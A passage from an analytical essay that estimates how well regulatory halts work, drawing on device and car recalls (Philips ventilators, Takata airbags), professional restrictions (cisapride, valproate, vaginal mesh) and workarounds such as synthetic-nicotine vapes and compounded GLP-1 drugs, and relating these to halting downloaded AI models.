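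The FDA kept receiving reports of deaths after the recall. By May 2022 it had received more than 21,000 reports about the machines, 124 of them tied to deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Philips Respironics issues update on recalled mechanical ventilators tied to 124 deaths*. A later FDA count was 561 deaths among more than 116,000 reports, according to KERO's *561 deaths linked to recalled Philips sleep apnea machines, FDA says*.

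These numbers don't measure how many people the unretrieved machines harmed. A report does not establish what caused a death, the death may have happened before the recall, and publicity produces more reports. Philips concluded from its own tests that the sleep machines were not expected to cause appreciable harm. The FDA asked for more tests, which the company says confirmed the result.

The ventilator recall has taken longest. It was still under way on 6 May 2026, almost five years after it began, according to Philips Respironics (2026). Philips can replace only the machines it can find, though it has a strong reason to finish. The court decree limits its US sales at least until it has finished repairing, replacing or refunding the machines, and until then it must also hand over profits on certain devices that it may still sell.

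### Cars, and the Takata airbags

Vehicle recalls have better statistics than device recalls because every car has an identification number and most have a registered owner. The maker must write to the owner by first-class post and repair the fault for free, but nobody can force the owner to bring the car in. According to *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, makers had repaired an average of 65.8% of the vehicles in recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls as they age.

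Age matters because old cars change hands. Up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls get a new owner or a new address every year, and dealers may legally sell a used car without doing the repair. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters. If that were true across the industry, about 15% of all owners would miss the notice, and another 19% would receive it and not act. In surveys and interviews that NHTSA cites, about 40% of owners named inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair, and some thought the letter was a scam.

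Most recall repairs happen early. NHTSA (2026) lists the quarterly results of a small Toyota recall of 1,716 vehicles with an airbag that might not deploy. Toyota had repaired 660 of them (38%) by the first quarterly report, 1,104 by the second and 1,245 by the third. The next three quarters added only 60, 54 and 30, bringing the total to 1,389 (81%), and Toyota classed 135 vehicles as unreachable. Across the recalls in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, completion rates after eight quarters range from 0% to 100%.

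The largest vehicle recall in American history covers Takata's airbag inflators, which can explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Counts of what remained unrepaired come from different sources and use different units, and the recall kept growing, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

| Date | Source | Still unrepaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Insurance Journal (2017), from the recall's independent monitor | 20 million of 31.5 million vehicles | 64% |
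| January 2020 | Axios (2020), from NHTSA | 15.9 million of about 56 million inflators | 28% |
| January 2021 | NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) | About 17 million of 67 million inflators | 25% |
| 2026 | CarDealershipGuy News, from the vehicle-history company CARFAX | 4.8 million of more than 40 million vehicles | about 12% |

The 2021 figure is the newest official total here. NHTSA has since published partial counts, such as the 225,000 unrepaired vehicles from Fiat Chrysler's American arm reported in the agency's February 2026 *Consumer Alert*.

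Some of the improvement comes from owners scrapping cars rather than repairing them, which can make compliance with a recall of any durable product look better than it is. CARFAX counted 6 million unrepaired vehicles two years before its latest figure, and it estimates that owners scrap 4.5% of vehicles each year. At that rate, scrapping would account for about 530,000 of the 1.2 million drop since then, or nearly half. The true share is probably higher because Takata cars are much older than average.

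People continued to die while the recalls were under way. In September 2024, NHTSA confirmed the 28th American death, from a 2018 crash that happened years after the recalls began (Insurance Journal, 2024).

Repair rates can be much higher when someone makes a serious effort. In early 2018, some 2006 Ford Ranger trucks were so dangerous that owners got a "do not drive" warning, and Ford authorized its dealers to tow them in for free. Owners were still slow to respond at first. In *Low Completion Rates on 'Do Not Drive' Warning*, NHTSA reported that 49.2% of 33,320 trucks had been repaired and pleaded with the remaining owners to bring theirs in. But NHTSA's end-of-year update reported that the rate rose from 6% in January to 82% in October, and that the rate for the riskiest old Hondas reached 96%.

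Repair rates also depend on who contacts the owner. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times those from manufacturers' notices alone, and emails from Virginia's toll road operator did eight to ten times better than other methods. These bodies had more recent addresses, and owners trusted them more than they trusted a company that might want to sell them something.

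Australia went further and made the Takata recall compulsory in February 2018, with a deadline of the end of 2020. By then carmakers had dealt with 99.9% of 3.06 million vehicles, according to the Australian Treasury. That figure includes about 312,000 vehicles that still had their old airbags, according to the country's consumer regulator, the ACCC, which deemed them compliant for reasons such as scrapping or theft. Carmakers therefore replaced the airbags in roughly 90% of the vehicles.

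NHTSA credits Australia's ban on registering unrepaired vehicles. The ban very likely increased repairs, because owners who ignored recall letters could no longer legally drive their vehicles. But Australia also set a legal deadline for the manufacturers, so we can't tell how much each measure contributed.

### A value for *c*

For a durable product that the public owns, about two thirds is a sensible starting value for *c* a year or two after the notice. A few months after the notice, it may be under 40%. It can reach 90% if somebody tracks down each owner, or if owners can't legally use the product without complying. Hospitals with a few hundred ventilators on record can do even better. For a single-use product such as Elevidys, how much is returned matters much less.

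Two thirds is probably too high an estimate of compliance with a halt order that takes the product away. Drivers who answer a recall letter get the same car back with a safer airbag, at no charge, and a third still don't get the repair. Most Philips owners could expect a working machine in return. People who kept their magnetic devices would have received nothing they valued for giving them up. GAO doesn't report how many refused, so there is no good number for orders of this kind, which are the ones that matter for AI models people have already downloaded.

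Even the generous figure lowers the earlier estimate. If *c* is 0.66 instead of 0.8 in the invented case of 1,000 machines, and the other three numbers stay the same, the share of use that the order stops while in force falls from 58% to 48%. The expected share stopped after a year falls from 40% to 33%.

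## Doctors and hospitals that go on using a restricted product

Unlike the people who kept their magnetic devices after a recall, doctors and hospitals answer to licensing bodies, employers and insurers, which might make them more likely to obey. But the halts they have to carry out are often partial. The product stays available for some patients, and a professional decides case by case who qualifies. A professional exception is a rule that leaves this decision to doctors or hospitals. How much use continues under one depends heavily on who else has to agree. In the cases below, the fall in use ranges from almost nothing to more than 99%.

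### A letter about cisapride

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, went on sale in the United States in 1993. It could disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally, in people who had certain other illnesses or who took drugs that interfere with the body's breakdown of cisapride, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA declared cisapride contraindicated for these patients, meaning they should not take it. The agency added this to the boxed warning on the label, and the manufacturer, Janssen, wrote to doctors about the change.

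In *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared 24,840 patients who received cisapride in the year before the warning with 22,459 who received it in the year after. The patients came from two managed care organizations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of patients whose medical records showed something the label ruled out fell from 26% to 24% at one managed care organization, from 30% to 28% at the other, and from 60% to 58% in the Medicaid programme.

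These are falls of about 8%, 7% and 3% from each site's starting level. Total users also fell by 10%, so the number of contraindicated users fell further, by 13% to 17% if each site lost the same proportion of its users. There was no comparison group, so some of that decline may have had nothing to do with the warning.

Smalley and colleagues also looked separately at patients who started cisapride after the warning, and found only minor reductions there too. Doctors were still starting new patients on the drug when the label said those patients should not have it. Reluctance to disturb a treatment that seems to be working is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the small change.

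Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA needed better ways to communicate. That is probably part of the answer, but the 1998 letter wasn't the first warning. *Drug utilization of cisapride and contraindicated drugs*, by Guo, Jones and colleagues, lists earlier label changes and letters in February and October 1995, so the doctors who respond to letters may already have changed their habits. The warning also wasn't binding, since American doctors may legally prescribe a drug against its label. The danger often came from a second prescription, which a different doctor might have written. Most patients at risk would have come to no visible harm, so a doctor who ignored the letter would rarely have learned that it mattered. The records don't show which doctors had missed the warning and which knew about it and went ahead, and better communication helps only those who missed it.

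The FDA then issued a stricter warning in early 2000, telling doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and only after an electrocardiogram (Gottlieb, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*, 2000). By the end of 1999 there had been 341 reports of heart rhythm abnormalities in people taking the drug, including 80 deaths (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000). In March Janssen announced that it would stop marketing the drug in July, except through a limited-access programme. Until then, doctors could prescribe cisapride to anyone and were supposed to leave out patients at risk. Under the programme, patients could get it only if they met set criteria and other treatments had not helped them.

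### Valproate and the signed form

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, it can cause malformations such as spina bifida and harm the child's brain development. A complete ban would also be dangerous, because no other drug controls some people's seizures, which can be fatal.

The UK therefore made the exception conditional. Since 2018 valproate has been contraindicated for women who could become pregnant unless they follow a Pregnancy Prevention Programme, according to GPnotebook, a reference site for British doctors. The patient has to understand the risks and agree to take steps to avoid pregnancy, which in practice means effective contraception, a yearly review with a specialist and a signed form. Unlike American doctors who received a letter about cisapride, British specialists had to act before treatment could continue, though the specialist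 was normally also the person who thought the patient should have the drug.

NHS England publishes the official counts in its *Medicines and Pregnancy Registry*, which it set up partly to show the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, how well the programme was working. In April 2018, 27,450 girls and women under 55 in England received valproate. By September 2025 the number had fallen 49%, to 13,910. The count for September 2020 was 22,095 in the registry's first edition, according to SPS's *Medicines in Pregnancy Registry*, a commentary by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service. NHS England warns against comparing editions, but their counts for April 2018 differ by only two people, so the comparison is probably safe here. The number fell by roughly 9% a year both before and after September 2020.

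Some of that decline came from patients ageing out of the count rather than from doctors' decisions. Nearly half of the patients in September 2025 were aged 45 to 54. If their ages are evenly spread, about 650 of them, nearly 5% of all patients, turn 55 each year and leave the count. New patients add to it. In September 2020, 195 girls and women started valproate, down from 241 a year before.

The programme was meant to prevent pregnancies exposed to valproate, but they have continued. Between April 2018 and September 2025, 366 women had a valproate prescription in a month in which they were pregnant, or about 49 a year. That is a fifth of the 1,797 women on the register who conceived in that period, but the fraction does not measure disobedience, because many of the others had stopped valproate long before they conceived, and some of the 366 may have followed every rule and had their contraception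 fail. Some women appear to have stopped in time. Public Health Scotland's *Anti Seizure Medications in Pregnancy Summary* (2024) counted 55 pregnancies over five and a half years in which the woman had a valproate prescription in the year before the pregnancy but none during it.

According to MHRA's *Valproate report review and expert advice*, the agency reviewed the programme because it was concerned that prescribers were not following it consistently and that pregnancies were still being exposed, and because new data pointed to possible harm in male patients. Since January 2024, two specialists have had to agree independently, and document, that no other treatment is effective or tolerable before anyone under 55, male or female, starts valproate. There is a narrow alternative for patients to whom the reproductive risks don't apply. Women already taking the drug need a second specialist's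 agreement at their next annual review. Three counts in seven and a half years are too few to tell whether this sped up the decline.

### The pause on vaginal mesh

On 9 July 2018, NHS Improvement and NHS England wrote to the heads of England's hospitals, telling them to postpone tape operations for stress incontinence wherever this was clinically safe (*Vaginal mesh*, 2018). Stress incontinence is leaking when a woman coughs or exercises, and surgeons treat it by placing the tape, a strip of synthetic mesh, under the urethra. The operation had helped many women, but some had suffered severe complications. The pause also covered mesh that surgeons insert through the vagina to treat prolapse.

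The order went to hospitals, which control who operates on whom. It didn't come from the product regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA had seen no new evidence that would prompt it to act, so manufacturers could still sell the tape.

Baroness Cumberlege, whose safety review had recommended the pause, and the chief medical officer both wanted exceptions for women who had no good alternative, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review Update* (2018). The Mesh Pause Clinical Advisory Group, a panel of specialists, then wrote the conditions for these exceptions. A team with at least two consultant surgeons had to agree that the operation was appropriate and could not wait. The hospital's medical director was accountable for each case, and someone outside the treating team had to check it. The medical director also had to interview the surgeon beforehand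 and approve their competence.

The group told surgeons not to substitute biological mesh for synthetic, which closed off one obvious workaround. Clinical trials and hernia repairs could still continue. Surgeons could also go on inserting prolapse mesh through the abdomen, under the same kind of scrutiny, and were still doing so in 2023, according to Hughes (2023), in *Mesh Patients Resource for GPs*.

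In *Analysis of functional urological surgery trends 2013–2024 in England*, Spazzapan, Evans and colleagues (2026) counted operations for female stress incontinence in the national hospital data. Bulking agents (third column) are injections that narrow the urethra.

| Year | Tape insertions | Bulking agents | Other non-mesh operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 11,966 | 711 | 259 | 12,936 |
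| 2017–18 | 4,520 | 1,994 | 444 | 6,958 |
| 2018–19 | 765 | 3,207 | 770 | 4,742 |
| 2019–20 | 18 | 3,769 | 1,007 | 4,794 |
| 2023–24 | 4 | 2,405 | 629 | 3,038 |

Tape insertions had already fallen by 62% in the four years before the pause, so obedience doesn't explain all of the later fall. They fell by 38% in the last of those years, and at that pace there would have been about 1,700 in 2019–20. There were 18, so the pause seems to have stopped about 99% of the operations that would otherwise have happened.

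The pause also worked quickly. Most of the 765 insertions in 2018–19 came before it. A minister, Doyle-Price (2019), told Parliament in *Surgical Mesh Implants* that surgeons had done about 31 of the restricted procedures up to March 2019. That count excludes July, when the detailed guidance was issued partway through the month.

The data don't include operations that patients paid for privately in private hospitals, although the rules were meant to apply there too. The health service found that some hospitals had miscoded procedures, according to a 2022 ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Some yearly counts are as low as four, so a few coding errors could account for much of the remaining recorded use.

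Other operations replaced only some of the lost tape insertions. The increase in non-mesh procedures made up for about half of the loss in 2019–20, but only 13% by 2023–24. The pandemic is one likely reason, since the median wait for non-mesh surgery rose from 88 days to 210 from 2020–21 onward. Spazzapan and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that the publicity put some patients off and that better counselling led some women to choose treatment without surgery. They worry that a large group of women is going untreated.

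The pause has not ended. The government had set six conditions for lifting it, including proper training for surgeons, a register of every operation and new guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments. NICE published its guidelines in April 2019, with mesh slings among the options that women could choose, but the British Association of Urological Surgeons (BAUS) advised its members to keep to the pause anyway (*SUI mesh complications*). Hospitals did not begin submitting data to the register until March 2025, according to NHS England's *Pelvic Organ Prolapse and Stress Urinary Incontinence Registry (POPSUI)*, and the last English providers were due to join in summer 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Surgical Mesh Implants*. BAUS's *Pelvic Organ Prolapse Stress Urinary Incontinence* warns that hospitals' failure to submit data may delay the end of the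 pause, so surgeons who want to use the slings again depend on their colleagues to submit it. In July 2026 NICE reviewed the newer evidence and decided that the restrictions on transvaginal mesh were still appropriate (*July 2026 exceptional surveillance of urinary incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse*).

The pause, which started with postponed appointments, has therefore lasted more than eight years. In the earlier formula, *q*, the chance that the order is still in force, has turned out to be 1. A halt that ends only when someone has built a register can easily last longer than one with an expiry date.

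### When an exception becomes a loophole

| Halt | What professionals received | Who had to agree to an exception | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisapride, US, 1998 | A new label and a letter | The prescriber | Contraindicated share of users down by 2 percentage points in a year |
| Valproate, UK, 2018 | Conditions on prescribing | A specialist and the patient, and from 2024 a second specialist | Girls and women in England receiving it down 49% in seven and a half years |
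| Mesh tape, England, 2018 | An instruction to hospitals | Two consultant surgeons and the medical director | Insertions down 99.6% between 2017–18 and 2019–20 |

The way each halt was carried out explains this ranking better than medical need does. Heartburn is rarely an emergency, so cisapride should have been the easiest of the three to give up, yet doctors barely changed how they used it. An operation needs a theatre, a team and a date, so a hospital can see it coming and stop it, whereas one person can write a prescription in a minute. Other differences make the comparison much less certain, though. Surgeons also faced publicity and lawsuits over mesh, and they could postpone operations without the risk of seizure that comes with stopping valproate suddenly.

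An exception to a restriction can be too loose or too strict, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 patients a year receive a product and 50 of them really need it. If each doctor decides alone and approves 90% of patients regardless of need, 900 go on receiving it and the exception is a loophole. Suppose instead that an independent panel approves 90% of those who need the product and 2% of the others. Then 45 + 19 = 64 patients continue, and only five who needed it go without. Finally, suppose the panel demands so much work that doctors apply for only a fifth of the patients in need and for nobody else. Ten patients continue. Measured only by the fall in use, which is 99%, this is the most successful halt, but 40 people have lost a treatment that they needed and that the rules allowed.

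The mesh pause may be closer to the last of these than to the second. The health service expected that tape would be the only workable treatment for some women. If that were true of even 1% of the women who had the operation in 2017–18, there would be about 45 exceptions a year. The highest count in any full year of the pause is 18. But nobody knows the percentage, and some women who might have qualified may have chosen other treatments.

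The exception may also get harder to use over time. Surgeons have to show that they have kept up the skill, but hardly anyone can when the whole country does only a handful of insertions a year. The alternatives have a similar problem. Lor, Taithongchai and colleagues (2026), in *Current practice of colposuspension in the United Kingdom*, surveyed surgeons who do colposuspension, an older operation that lifts the neck of the bladder with stitches. Of the 53 who replied, 79% did ten or fewer a year. The figure is rough because only about 12% of the urogynaecologists contacted answered, but the health service had warned in its first letter that many surgeons lacked the training for non-tape operations.

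An exception is likely to become a loophole when the person who wants to use the product also decides whether the exception applies, and nobody else sees the decision. Cisapride had both problems. Valproate decisions were recorded, but until 2024 they usually rested on one specialist's judgment. The MHRA added a second specialist and kept the exception, which makes sense because some patients can't safely do without the drug. An exception prevents harm only if the people who qualify can get it, so a regulator should be as suspicious when almost no exceptions are granted as when too many are.

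When professionals carry out a halt, *c*, the share of the use that stops, therefore depends mostly on how access to the product is controlled. It is about 0.1 when the only control is a letter, and can exceed 0.95 when a hospital has to approve each case in advance. Valproate probably falls somewhere between, but its registry counts lawful and forbidden prescriptions together, so we can't calculate *c* from it.

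## Workarounds that keep a halted product on sale

When English surgeons had to postpone tape operations, an advisory panel also told them not to use biological mesh instead. Most halts are ordered with less foresight. A regulator has to describe what it is stopping, and a seller can try to get around the halt by changing nearly any part of that description: what the product contains, which legal category it belongs to, who sells it, or where it comes from. The share of stopped use that returns in these ways is *w*, which was 0.2 in the invented case of 1,000 machines. It has probably been much higher in the American markets for nicotine vapes and weight-loss injections.

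### Changing the formula

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products, which it defined as products made or derived from tobacco. Synthetic nicotine is the same chemical, but vapes containing it fell outside the definition. In July 2020 the FDA told Puff Bar, a brand of fruit-flavoured disposable vapes, to leave the market, and the company stopped its US sales. The brand returned in early 2021 with synthetic nicotine. In that year's federal survey of young people, high-school vapers named Puff Bar as their usual brand more often than any other.

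Congress closed the gap for every maker at once in March 2022 by extending the definition to nicotine from any source. Makers then had until mid-July to get authorization or stop selling, so the workaround was lawful for about 17 months. A survey of teenagers suggests that most of the brand's earlier use returned, though it didn't measure sales. Sales of unauthorized vapes continued after the change, for reasons that have more to do with who sells them than with the definition.

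### Changing the legal category

Semaglutide (sold by Novo Nordisk as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold by Eli Lilly as Mounjaro and Zepbound) are diabetes and weight-loss drugs known as GLP-1s. From 2022 demand exceeded supply, and the FDA put both on its list of drugs in shortage. This allowed pharmacies to sell compounded versions, which they mix themselves without FDA approval.

US law has two routes for compounding drugs, known by their section numbers. A 503A pharmacy mixes a drug for an individual patient who has a prescription. A 503B "outsourcing facility" can make large batches, but only from ingredients on an FDA list of clinical needs or for drugs in shortage. Neither may routinely make what is essentially a copy of a commercially available drug. A shortage suspends that restriction, so both had to stop making copies when the FDA declared the shortages over. The dates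 below come from a notice that the FDA (2026) has updated since October 2024.

| Drug | Shortage over | Last day for 503A pharmacies | Last day for 503B facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirzepatide | 2 October 2024, reaffirmed 19 December | 5 March 2025 (first set for 18 February) | 19 March 2025 |
| Semaglutide | 21 February 2025 | 24 April 2025 (first set for 22 April) | 22 May 2025 |

A trade association of compounders sued over both tirzepatide and semaglutide. The tirzepatide suit sent the FDA's first decision back to the agency, which gave pharmacies 78 more days, and they gained another 15 while waiting for a judge's ruling. The semaglutide suit gave them two more days. Fortune reported that Barclays analysts expected pharmacies to stop making the copies eventually.

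But the FDA did not order any pharmacy by name to stop. It had only announced when it would no longer overlook copies, and the law defines a copy narrowly enough that sellers can avoid the definition. For a 503A pharmacy, the agency treats a drug as a copy if it has the same active ingredient in a similar strength and the patient takes it by the same route, unless a change makes, in the prescriber's documented judgment, a significant difference for a particular patient. So a seller who adds vitamin B12 or picks an unusual dose can call the drug "personalized". This also changes the formula, but only to move the product into a category the deadlines didn't cover.

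*Non-Traditional Channels* (Greenwalt, Thiesen and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the health-data company IQVIA, found that compounded prescriptions for both drugs kept rising after the deadlines. More than 80% of them contained an added ingredient such as a B vitamin, and that share had grown as the shortage ended.

The analysis gives no prescription counts, but it is enough for a rough value of *w*. Suppose pharmacies filled 100 compounded prescriptions a month before the deadlines, 40 of them with additives, and 100 a month afterwards, 80 of them with additives. Plain copies fell by 40 and versions with additives rose by 40, so *w* is 1. Whatever the starting mix, *w* is 1 as long as the total holds steady, because versions with additives have replaced all the plain copies that stopped.

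Actual total sales rose, though some of that growth would have happened without the deadlines. Suppose sales would otherwise have grown by 50% with the same mix, to 90 plain copies and 60 versions with additives. Instead they grew by 25%, to 25 plain copies and 100 versions with additives. Then the deadlines stopped 65 sales of plain copies, and versions with additives replaced 40 of them, so *w* is about 0.62.

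### How many patients

Estimates of how many Americans use compounded versions have gone up since the deadlines, but they come from people who counted differently.

| Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Hundreds of thousands | Bankers, reported by Fortune |
| Before the semaglutide deadlines | About 1 million, semaglutide only | Novo Nordisk, reported by EMARKETER |
| January 2026 | Up to 1.5 million | Novo Nordisk's chief executive, reported by BNN Bloomberg |
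| May–June 2026 | 18% of current users, or about 5 million | Gallup |

Novo had expected the million patients to move to the branded drug. According to EMARKETER's *3 reasons the compounded GLP-1 market is still active*, they didn't, and Novo's chief executive called the copycat market "of equal size" to the company's own business. In July 2025 Novo cut its forecast of that year's sales growth from as much as 21% to at most 14%, and blamed compounders (Michigan Public (2025)). It had an interest in blaming them, since it was also losing ground to Lilly. The later figure of 1.5 million comes from its chief executive's remarks at a healthcare conference (BNN Bloomberg (2026)).

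The estimate from Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) is more than three times as large. Gallup found that 11% of adults were taking these drugs for weight loss and that 18% of those were on a compounded version, or about 2% of all adults. That estimate rests on roughly 100 people in the sample, and another 13% of users didn't know whether theirs was a brand-name drug. But in 2024 only 3% of adults were taking any such drug, so unless at least two thirds of them were on compounded versions, more Americans use compounded versions now than in 2024.

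Nearly as many current users had switched from a brand to a compounded version (about 6.5%) as had switched the other way (about 7.3%). Gallup also reports that 36% of compounded users had switched from a brand and only 11% of brand users had switched from a compounded version, and concludes that compounding is gaining momentum, but brand users are far more numerous.

Greenwalt and colleagues found that 2% of patients taking compounded drugs switched to a brand-name version in a month. At that rate, compounders would lose about a fifth of these patients in a year, but new customers seem to have more than made up for the loss.

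Between August and October 2025, University of Colorado researchers posed as customers and called weight-loss clinics and medical spas in Oklahoma and West Virginia. Drug Topics' *New Study Finds Compounded GLP-1s Remain Robust Despite End of Shortages* (2026) reports that of 75 that offered compounded GLP-1s, 92% offered semaglutide and 87% tirzepatide. The researchers had picked those 75 because they sold compounded versions, so the percentages don't show how many clinics had stopped. Pieters (2026), in *Study Finds Some Medical Spas Still Selling Compounded Weight-Loss Drugs*, quotes the lead author as saying the market "didn't shrink", but the study has no count from before the deadlines.

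Only 44 of the 75 sellers confirmed that their product had an additive. Some of the other 31 may have relied on unusual doses to stay in business, and others may have been selling the forbidden copies.

### Hims & Hers and the warning letters

Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that prescribes and sells drugs online, was one of the most visible sellers. On 21 February 2025, shortly before the FDA declared the semaglutide shortage over, the company announced that it had bought a plant where it could make the copies from start to finish. An analyst at the investment bank Leerink wrote that Hims would now have to sell semaglutide mainly in personalized doses. Novo briefly partnered with Hims to sell the brand-name drug, then ended the partnership over the compounded versions. That summer Hims was advertising compounded semaglutide at $199 a month to customers who paid for a year upfront. On 9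 September 2025, four and a half months after the pharmacies' deadline, the FDA sent Hims a warning letter about selling unapproved and misbranded drugs (MedShadow).

Noom also openly began selling small doses of compounded semaglutide, saying it was following FDA guidance. Novo sued 14 companies, including Mochi Health, whose chief executive said she would keep letting providers prescribe as they saw fit.

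The FDA sent more than 40 letters to compounding pharmacies in late 2025 (epocrates), then 30 to telehealth companies on 3 March 2026 (Boubker) and 25 more in June. *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the June letters objected to claims that, for example, the ingredients were clinically studied or came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". The March letters were also about advertising, and a company can satisfy a letter about advertising by editing its website.

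A few actions targeted the workaround itself. In April 2026 the FDA proposed to keep semaglutide and tirzepatide off the list of bulk ingredients that 503B facilities may use. That month it also warned that semaglutide mixed with B12 may count as a copy of the two separate products if both ingredients are within 10% of the strengths on sale. It said it did not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions for a given copy in a month. Thresholds like these make the rule easier to enforce, but sellers can also use them to work out how much they must change to avoid it.

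The most direct challenge came on 18 September 2026, in an FDA letter to Empower Pharmacy of Houston. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reported that the agency accused Empower of making copies in "inordinate amounts". A Taiwanese report, *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), said inspectors found prescriptions that showed no individual judgment about the patient, and many others that repeated the same wording. The FDA said that adding B12 or niacinamide, another B vitamin, did not establish a significant difference, and it suspected the additions were a pretext because of the volumes Empower shipped. It also criticized the preset menus that telehealth platforms offer prescribers.

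The letter came almost 17 months after the semaglutide deadline for pharmacies and ten months after the inspection. It is not a court ruling or a general ban on compounding.

The exception for personalized drugs has the same weakness that cisapride had, in that the people who profit from the decision also arrange it. AJMC (2026) described a secret-shopper study of online sellers in which sites with compounded versions were more likely to steer customers towards personalized doses or added B12. After a customer asked for a refund, one site overruled a clinician who had refused the prescription.

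Some sellers do stop when told. According to *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice* (Grabish, 2026), a former pharmacist in California agreed to end online sales of unapproved weight-loss injections after a warning. He was one man with a website, so he had much less business to protect than Hims.

At a health industry conference in November, supporters of compounding argued that it lowers prices, widens access and helps patients who need an individual version (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*). Some patients surely do need one, and their prescriptions are a lawful alternative, so counting all compounded use as evasion makes *w* a little too high. Price seems to be the main attraction. Novo's chief executive said the compounders had won customers who were "price sensitive", and in January 2026 the company launched a Wegovy pill from $149 a month, below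 the price at Hims. Cheaper lawful drugs may eventually reduce *w* more than the letters have.

### Changing the seller, and the country

In the United States a vape needs FDA authorization before it goes on sale. For years the agency let unauthorized products stay on the market while their makers applied, and it authorized none until October 2021. A denial applies only to that maker's product, so another company can bring out a similar vape under a new name the next week.

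Firms that don't expect to obey the law may never apply for authorization, so denials fall on the firms most likely to respect them. Suppose 100 people vape, 60 using products from firms that obey and 40 using products from firms that don't, and a regulator halts every product. The first 60 lose their supply. If half of them switch to the disobedient firms and the rest quit, 70 people still vape. Use has fallen by 30%, but the disobedient firms have gone from 40 customers to 70 and now supply everyone who still vapes. If their products are also more harmful, the halt may have increased the total harm.

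US vape sales give some evidence that restricting one product shifts buyers to another that the restriction leaves out, though this shift is hard to separate from market growth. In early 2020 the FDA began acting against flavoured vapes with replaceable cartridges, such as Juul's, but not against disposable ones. Disposables rose from about 25% of units sold at the start of 2020 to 52% at the end of 2022, according to checkout data from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysis. Total sales rose over the same period from 15.5 million units every four weeks to 22.7 million. Four-week sales of cartridges therefore fell by less than a million units, while those of disposables rose by about eight million. Buyers switching from cartridges can explain most of that rise only if cartridge sales would otherwise have grown a great deal.

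The newest figure for the unauthorized share is 86%, from *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (Burr, 2026). Richard Burr, who represented North Carolina in Congress for 28 years, does not name the source of the estimate or say whether it counts devices or dollars. He wants the FDA to authorize more vapes, and a large illegal market helps his argument. On the other hand, estimates based on checkout data tend to be too low because they miss most vape shops and online sellers. The 86% figure also combines products that switched to a new seller with products whose makers ignored the law.

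The percentage of sales that are unauthorized can also fall without any company taking a product off the market. In May 2026 the FDA authorized four flavoured vapes, two of them neither tobacco nor menthol, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026). Their sales now count as authorized.

It can still give a rough *w*. Before October 2021 practically every vape on sale was unauthorized. Assume that the market has stayed the same size and that delivered stock runs out quickly, so that *c* is 1. Then the unauthorized share today is the part that never stopped plus the part that stopped and came back:

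*0.86 = (1 − s) + s × w*

Solving this gives *w* = 1 − 0.14/*s*. Nobody knows *s*, but *w* is 0.53 if the firms that obeyed had 30% of the market, 0.72 if they had half, and 0.83 if they had 80%. If the market has grown since 2021, *w* is higher in every case, and at 16% growth it reaches 1.

The orders that firms obeyed may also have been invalid. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products and ruled that the FDA had unlawfully applied a standard amounting to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). Overturning a denial doesn't authorize the product. But a maker that stopped selling because of one of these denials lost customers it could have kept by ignoring the order. Other firms will probably remember that when they are next ordered to halt.

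Many unauthorized vapes come from abroad, where an FDA letter has little force, so the agency has to intercept them on the way in. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign-made products. Even large seizures can have little effect on supply. In September 2025 US officials announced the seizure of 4.7 million unauthorized vapes in Chicago, the largest of its kind, which equaled about six days of sales at the late-2022 rate. Supplying a product from elsewhere is even easier when it is an online service, and Italians used virtual private networks to reach a blocked chatbot.

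Compounding also seems to have shifted towards sellers with lighter oversight. According to TechTarget, 503B facilities made most of the compounded GLP-1s during the shortage. These facilities must follow federal manufacturing standards, from which 503A pharmacies are exempt. The deadlines ended all 503B production while prescriptions kept rising, so much of the work has probably moved to the exempt pharmacies. In the clinic study, four of the 21 suppliers whose licences the researchers could check had no licence for sterile compounding, though that may have been just as common before the deadlines.

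### Values for *w*

| What changed | Case | Rough *w* | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Synthetic nicotine in Puff Bar, 2021–22 | Close to 1 while the gap was open | Rests on a survey of teenagers |
| Legal category | Compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide, 2025–26 | 0.6 to 1 | No prescription counts before and after |
| Seller and place of supply | Unauthorized vapes, 2021–26 | 0.5 to 1 | Unsourced market share and unknown *s* |

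In the invented case, with *c* at 0.66 and *w* at 0.2, a halt stopped 48% of use while it was in force. That share falls to 30% if *w* is 0.5 and to 12% if *w* is 0.8. If the order has a 70% chance of still standing after a year, the expected share of use stopped at that point is 21% with *w* at 0.5 and 8% with *w* at 0.8.

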